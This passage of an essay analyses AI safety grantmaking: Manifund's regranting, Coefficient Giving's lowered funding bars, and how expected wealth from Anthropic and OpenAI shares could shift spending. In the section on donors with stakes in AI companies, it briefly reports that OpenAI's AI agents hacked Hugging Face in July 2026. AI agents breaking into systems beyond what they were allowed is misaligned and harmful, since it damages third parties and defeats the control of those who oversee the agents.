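Regrantors often already know what a foundation would need hours to find out. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had for example mentored Jesse Hoogland before becoming the main regrantor behind Hoogland's new group, Timaeus. In the formula above, h was small because Hubinger had done much of the investigation before anyone asked him for money.

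Manifund (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible, since most people who know the field have come across a few excellent projects that nobody is funding. The same reasoning favors keeping each person's budget small. One regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. A grantmaker at a large foundation whose time is valued at $15,000 an hour could justify spending less than half an hour on a request of that size. Long founded Eleos AI a year after the grant, and it has since raised more than $2 million.

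The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Manifund made 234 AI safety grants in 2025 with one member of staff, while Coefficient Giving made 226 with a staff of 70. But Manifund's grants totaled about $6 million, compared with Coefficient Giving's $400 million, and the comparison leaves out the hours that regrantors put in. Manifund hopes to raise $2 million to $5 million for regranting in 2026. Regranting can therefore fund many small projects that large funders have no time for, but at this size it does little to help those funders spend their money.

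#### What the Timaeus grant can prove

Manifund writes that a few successes can prove the value of its program, because giving depends on rare hits. Its main example is Timaeus. At the 53-fold return described earlier, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting.

The reasoning accounts for the program's failures, because the $5.2 million includes them. If one grant did more good than the whole budget could have done elsewhere, the program was worthwhile even if every other grant achieved nothing, as long as none did serious harm. But the $7.6 million measures money rather than impact, and using it here assumes that Timaeus would have received none of it without the regrant. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review written for Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have got its later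 funding anyway, and that the regrant let it start several months sooner. Hoogland is pretty sure that the early support played a significant role in what came later. But Manifund needs credit for at least 68% of the $7.6 million to cover its budget, which is hard to reconcile with Richardson's assessment.

Luck is a further problem. If dozens of small funders each made some speculative grants, a few would fund a success like Timaeus by chance, and donors would hear mostly from those few. A hit in 2023 is also weak evidence about whether the next $5 million will produce another. Manifund did look beyond its favorites by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank its regrants in retrospect, and it took its list of top hits from that ranking. But a list of the best grants can't show how good the average one was.

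Richardson also discussed three regrants that he thought fitted the program less well. All three were for $100,000 or more and went to established organizations that already had other funders. One regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, gave $250,000 to a new publication from the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson considered this a reasonable use of money, but a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's own work could have given to the center directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only a couple of weeks old and that another of his grants would have been a fairer example.

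A more convincing test would sample from all the regrants instead of the best or worst ones. Manifund publishes every regrant, so an outside reviewer could compare a random sample from 2023 with grants of similar size that the Long-Term Future Fund made that year.

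## How new and expected wealth changes the bar

Even a funder with enough grantmakers has to decide how much of its money to spend this year. Expecting more money can lead it to lower its bar before that money arrives. Coefficient Giving spent far more in 2025 and 2026 than before, partly because its main donors had become richer and partly because it expected other donors to arrive.

### Spending ahead of other donors

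Suppose a funder has $200 million to spend over two years, and the same opportunities come up each year. Under the logarithmic assumption, the next dollar does good in proportion to 1/F, where F is what all donors spend on the field that year. If nobody else is giving, the funder should spend $100 million a year. With any other split, it would make some grants in one year that were worse than grants it left unfunded in the other.

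Now the funder learns that other donors will put $100 million into the same work next year. If it keeps to its plan, the field will spend $100 million this year and $200 million next year, so this year's marginal grant will be twice as good as next year's. The funder should bring $50 million forward so that the total is $150 million in both years. The next dollar then does 100/150 as much good as before, so the bar falls by a third.

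If the other donors never come, the funder has $50 million left for the second year, and the bar is three times as high as in the first. The table shows each case for a funder whose bar was originally $50 million per basis point.

| | Field spending, year 1 | Field spending, year 2 | Bar, year 1 | Bar, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder expects no new money, and none comes | $100M | $100M | $50M | $50M |
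| Funder expects $100M, and it comes | $150M | $150M | $75M | $75M |
| Funder expects $100M, and it doesn't come | $150M | $50M | $75M | $25M |
| Funder expects nothing, and $100M comes | $100M | $200M | $50M | $100M |

In the third row, the funder supports projects that cost between $25 million and $75 million per basis point in the first year and has to drop them in the second.

The two possible mistakes are not equally bad. With logarithmic returns, spending $150 million in preparation for donors who never come does 2.4 times as much damage as spending only $100 million when they do. A funder that isn't sure should therefore lean towards caution. If the money arrives with probability q, the best first-year spending x, in millions of dollars, is the one that maximizes

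ln(x) + q × ln(300 − x) + (1 − q) × ln(200 − x)

With a 50% chance, x is about $116 million, less than the $125 million halfway between the two plans. With a 90% chance, it is only $139 million.

The example assumes that the new donors want to fund the same projects as the funder. If only $10 million of their $100 million would go to work that the funder supports, it should spend $105 million this year, and the bar falls by 5%. The change in the bar also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the value of the next dollar were inversely proportional to the square root of spending, the funder would still bring $50 million forward, but the bar would fall by 18% instead of 33%. If the donors then failed to appear, the bar would be 1.7 times as high in the second year as in the first.

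### The cut in the global health bar

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It also lowered its bar for all its global health and wellbeing work from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, reversing the doubling that followed the losses of 2022. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), every dollar must now do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health program can meet the new bar by saving a year of healthy life for $100, compared with $50 under the old one.

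The most important reason was the one in the example. Coefficient Giving expected considerably more money for this kind of work, from Good Ventures and from others. It wanted to save more lives now, while doing so costs less than it will once more funders are giving. It described the increase as a one-off surge, like that of the funder in the example, which spends $150 million this year and plans to spend $50 million next year.

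It gave three more reasons:

- Grantees need time to plan, hire and expand into new regions, so money today lets them make good use of larger sums later.
- Transformative AI, if all goes well, could make the world so much richer that global health needs less charity, which favors spending a fixed pot of money sooner.
- Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster, and Coefficient Giving now defers to it more.

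The announcement also warned that much of the expected money depends on the value of "some extremely volatile assets" and might never materialize.

Growth in Good Ventures' existing wealth moved the bar much less. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving reported that the foundation's available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. If spending had grown in proportion and returns were logarithmic, the bar would have fallen by a third, from 2,100x in 2023 to 1,400x. Coefficient Giving lowered it only to 2,000x, partly because years of searching had turned up more cost-effective projects.

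The July figures also give a reason not to rely on the logarithmic curve. The GiveWell budget grew almost sixfold while the bar only halved. Coefficient Giving thinks the returns to GiveWell's grants diminish more slowly than those to its other health work, because GiveWell has many other donors and pays for programs that can expand easily. When returns diminish slowly, a small change in the bar justifies a large change in spending.

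GiveWell had lowered its bar earlier in the year, from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. Coefficient Giving's new bar is roughly 4.5 times that benchmark, so GiveWell's was still higher. By the marginalist logic described earlier, money should keep moving to GiveWell until the two bars are equal, and Coefficient Giving expects the $1 billion to bring them closer.

#### The same bar in basis points

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published a comparable number for AI safety. But the health bar can be converted into a price per basis point for a donor who counts only people alive today. A basis point is again 800,000 expected deaths. If each of them costs 35 years of healthy life, the price is

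800,000 × 35 × $100 = $2.8 billion

At the old bar of $50 per year, it was $1.4 billion. For such a donor, the same AI project costing $2 billion per basis point was worse than Coefficient Giving's marginal health grant before July and better afterwards.

This is another break-even price. It caps the bar for AI safety grants but doesn't set it, because funders can still buy basis points for less. Coefficient Giving's AI bar didn't necessarily halve when its health bar did, because the AI bar depends on how much money the AI teams have and which projects they can find.

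### What Coefficient Giving has committed to AI safety

Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that in September 2026 it was on track to exceed $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization where Geoffrey Irving leads research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

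Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing good proposals, so it still has a bar, but the amounts aren't enough to work out where it is. Going from $351 million to $1 billion would have made the marginal grant about a third as good if the opportunities had stayed the same and returns were logarithmic, but neither condition is safe to assume.

The funder in the worked example shows why. Last year it spent $30 million on grants A, B and C, and this year it spends $40 million. There are at least three possible reasons:

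- It lowered its bar from $50 million to $100 million per basis point and added grant D.
- A new project, F, applied for a grant at $25 million per basis point. The funder added it and left the bar where it was.
- F had already applied last year, but nobody had time to read the application until the funder hired another grantmaker.

Spending rises by a third each time. If F explains the increase, an outsider can't tell even from a full list of the grants whether the funder found a better opportunity or hired more staff, because the list would be the same either way. The outsider would also need to know when F applied.

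Longer grants can also raise the totals, because the totals are for money committed rather than money spent each year. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI's renewal covers three years. If the typical grant had lasted one year in 2025 and two in 2026, commitments would have doubled without any organization having more to spend each year.

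#### Evidence for each explanation

Some of Coefficient Giving's reasons for spending faster on AI should also lower its bar. It is planning for a possible wave of new donors, and it believes money an organization receives today is worth more than money it receives in two years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking also thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. That possibility lowers the bar even if no new donors are coming. If the funder with $200 million thinks there is a 50% chance that next year's grants will be too late to matter, it should spend $133 million this year, which lowers its bar by a quarter.

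There is also evidence that funding opportunities improved. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with critics that the team had been short of grantmakers. But when the team tried to find out what it was missing, he said, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. If so, there was no large backlog of good applications for more staff to work through, and much of the later growth must have come from new projects, bigger plans or a lower bar. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its strongest grantees to make bigger plans, including higher salaries and larger budgets for computing power.

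Staff numbers have also grown. The technical team grew after 2024, which suggests that a staff shortage caused much of that year's low spending.

All three explanations are probably partly true. Coefficient Giving cut its health bar for reasons that mostly apply to AI as well, so its AI bar has most likely fallen too. But this is an inference, and public figures don't provide a good way to estimate the size of the fall.

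Coefficient Giving could settle much of this with data it already has. The most useful step would be to repeat the 2022–23 ranking with grants from 2024 and 2026 mixed together. If the weakest grants of 2026 ranked far below the weakest of 2024, the bar would have fallen. Staff could also look again at proposals they narrowly rejected in 2024. Many should pass now if the bar is lower, but few if the extra money went to better projects. To measure the effect of hiring, staff could count how many good applications were waiting for review each year, and for how long. Dividing each grant by the number of years it covers would show how much of the growth came from longer commitments.

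### The new fortunes

Most of the money that funders are expecting comes from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes where donations could come from. The table shows each source's value at the offer price, using TechCrunch's estimate of what employees have pledged.

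| Source | Value at $83 a share | When it could be given away |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112B | Founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year |
| Employees' pledged shares, plus the company's match | About $66B | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company | About $70B | No timetable |

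About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation program. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones.

The founders' pledges are the largest item and the least certain. Anthropic describes them in its stock market filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when to give or to whom. All the amounts rise and fall with the share price. TechCrunch valued the employees' shares, the match and the Public Benefit Fund at $156 billion when the stock was trading at roughly $95. By the end of the third day of trading, the stock had fallen to $87.64, reducing the total by $12 billion.

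Much of this money may go to other causes. In *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the pledge partly as a response to extreme concentration of wealth. The Public Benefit Fund might give money directly to particular groups of people, and its purposes include helping workers affected by AI.

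The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI. In July 2026, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, estimated that the foundation and Anthropic's donors together had about $400 billion for philanthropy, and that roughly half of it was the foundation's. He was speaking in a public debate with Stanford political theorist Rob Reich that appears in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* He expected some donors to defer to organizations like his, but only on well under half of the total, and on none of the foundation's money.

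#### How fast will they give?

If donors gave away 10% of their assets a year, $400 billion would yield $40 billion a year. Berger called the rate "not a crazy assumption" but stressed how uncertain it was. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he compared the sum to four or five Gates Foundations.

Reich thought it might be a radical overestimate. Even among the wealthy, he said, giving has stayed at about 1% to 1.5% a year through earlier waves of new fortunes. His main worry was donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no date by which the money must reach a charity. The firms that run them earn fees on the money that stays in them. Berger replied that these accounts pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answered that some accounts still sit untouched for a lifetime,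 and that young employees busy with their jobs will be tempted to leave the money there.

He also thought $40 billion might be too low, because people who expect AI to end scarcity within 10 or 20 years have little reason to save their donations for later.

The difference matters a lot for AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* implies that the field will receive about $1.8 billion in 2026. The next table assumes logarithmic returns and, for illustration only, that 5% of the new giving goes to AI safety.

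| Share of $400B given away each year | Total giving | To AI safety | Fall in the value of the marginal AI safety grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4B | $200M | 10% |
| 5% | $20B | $1B | 36% |
| 10% | $40B | $2B | 53% |

The bulletin's total already includes some money from the OpenAI Foundation, so these figures slightly overstate the effect. The bar could still stay almost the same or fall by more than half, depending only on how quickly the donors give.

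Coefficient Giving argues that even these sums are small compared with the problems that money could help solve. This argument is more plausible for global health than for AI safety. AI safety has no equivalent of cash transfers, so the same amount of money would probably lower its bar more than the bar for global health.

### If the money doesn't come

Funders also prepared for a windfall in 2022, when they expected tens of billions of dollars from FTX. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (August 2026) drew this comparison and noted that effective altruism was still reckoning with Bankman-Fried's fall.

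The comparison is only partly fair. Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud, while Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Thousands of people own its shares and will each decide for themselves what to give, so no one donor's bankruptcy or change of heart could cancel all the gifts. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animal welfare, said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

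But having many donors gives little protection if all of them hold AI shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the value or revenue of the leading AI companies is to drop drastically, for example by 80%, within two years. One commenter said Claude's answer was 10% and their own guess would have been higher, if anything. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn, the field's established donors, have a lot of money in AI too.

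A crash could therefore cost the funder in the two-year example part of its own money as well as the expected donations. If half of the $50 million it had kept was in AI shares and these lost 80% of their value, it would have $30 million left. Its second-year bar would then be five times as high as its first-year bar, instead of three times. The funder could avoid the loss on its shares by selling them before the crash, which Anthropic's employees mostly can't do before spring.

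One commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might be fine, because funding would be worth much less in that world. If AI progress stalled, the danger would be further away. In the example, if the crash also made every safety grant a third as valuable, the funder would have been right to spend $150 million in the first year. But Chen pointed out that a crash could take other forms. If the government shut down Anthropic in favor of a competitor, for example, the money would be gone but the danger would remain.

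In 2022 MacAskill advised preparing above all for a large increase in funding. The logarithmic calculation counts against this advice, because each dollar does less good when money is plentiful. The advice can still be right if the field needs years to build organizations that can use the money, and Coefficient Giving now makes much the same argument. An organization that doubles its staff in 2026 may be able to use five times as much money in 2028, while one that waits for the donors to arrive before growing will be two years behind.

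These organizations may come back for renewals that nobody can afford. A funder can reduce this risk by preferring projects that will finish on the money they already have, or by setting aside the full amount of a multi-year grant at the start.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Some new donors will fund research that could embarrass the companies that made them rich. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked two outside groups, including Redwood Research, to analyze the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

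Stan's point is mainly about the amount of money. If share prices fall, the budgets of the people who check on the companies will fall too. The donors' interests could also affect what they fund. A donor whose wealth and friends are at Anthropic may willingly fund technical research that the company can use, but hesitate to fund a campaign to stop companies from building more powerful AI. Such a donor has one bar for research and another for advocacy. If they require advocacy to do twice as much good per dollar, they will reject an advocacy project at $60 million per basis point while funding research at $100 million.

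Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said that groups like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, since governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. His second point is a good argument for accepting money from people with ties to AI companies when the alternative is no money, but it doesn't show that those ties don't affect which grants are made.

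Coefficient Giving and its main donors have also given up some possible gains. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025, he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would immediately donate any shares it receives through its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies. The shares will go to a charity that distributes bed nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

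These steps cover personal profit and Coefficient Giving's own investments. They don't change the position of Anthropic employees who give through Coefficient Giving while still working for the company. The founders would keep their ties to the company even after very large gifts. Sataua reports that under the company's planned structure, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast a controlling block of votes.

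Long grants give grantees some protection from both problems. An organization that already has funding for the next two or three years can publish an unwelcome finding without worrying about this year's renewal, and a fall in share prices won't immediately affect it.

Some organizations, such as Longview and METR, avoid the conflict by refusing AI companies' money. If other watchdogs do the same, the new wealth could lower the bar for most of the field while the bar for watchdogs stays high. A donor with no connection to AI companies could then do an unusual amount of good by supporting them.
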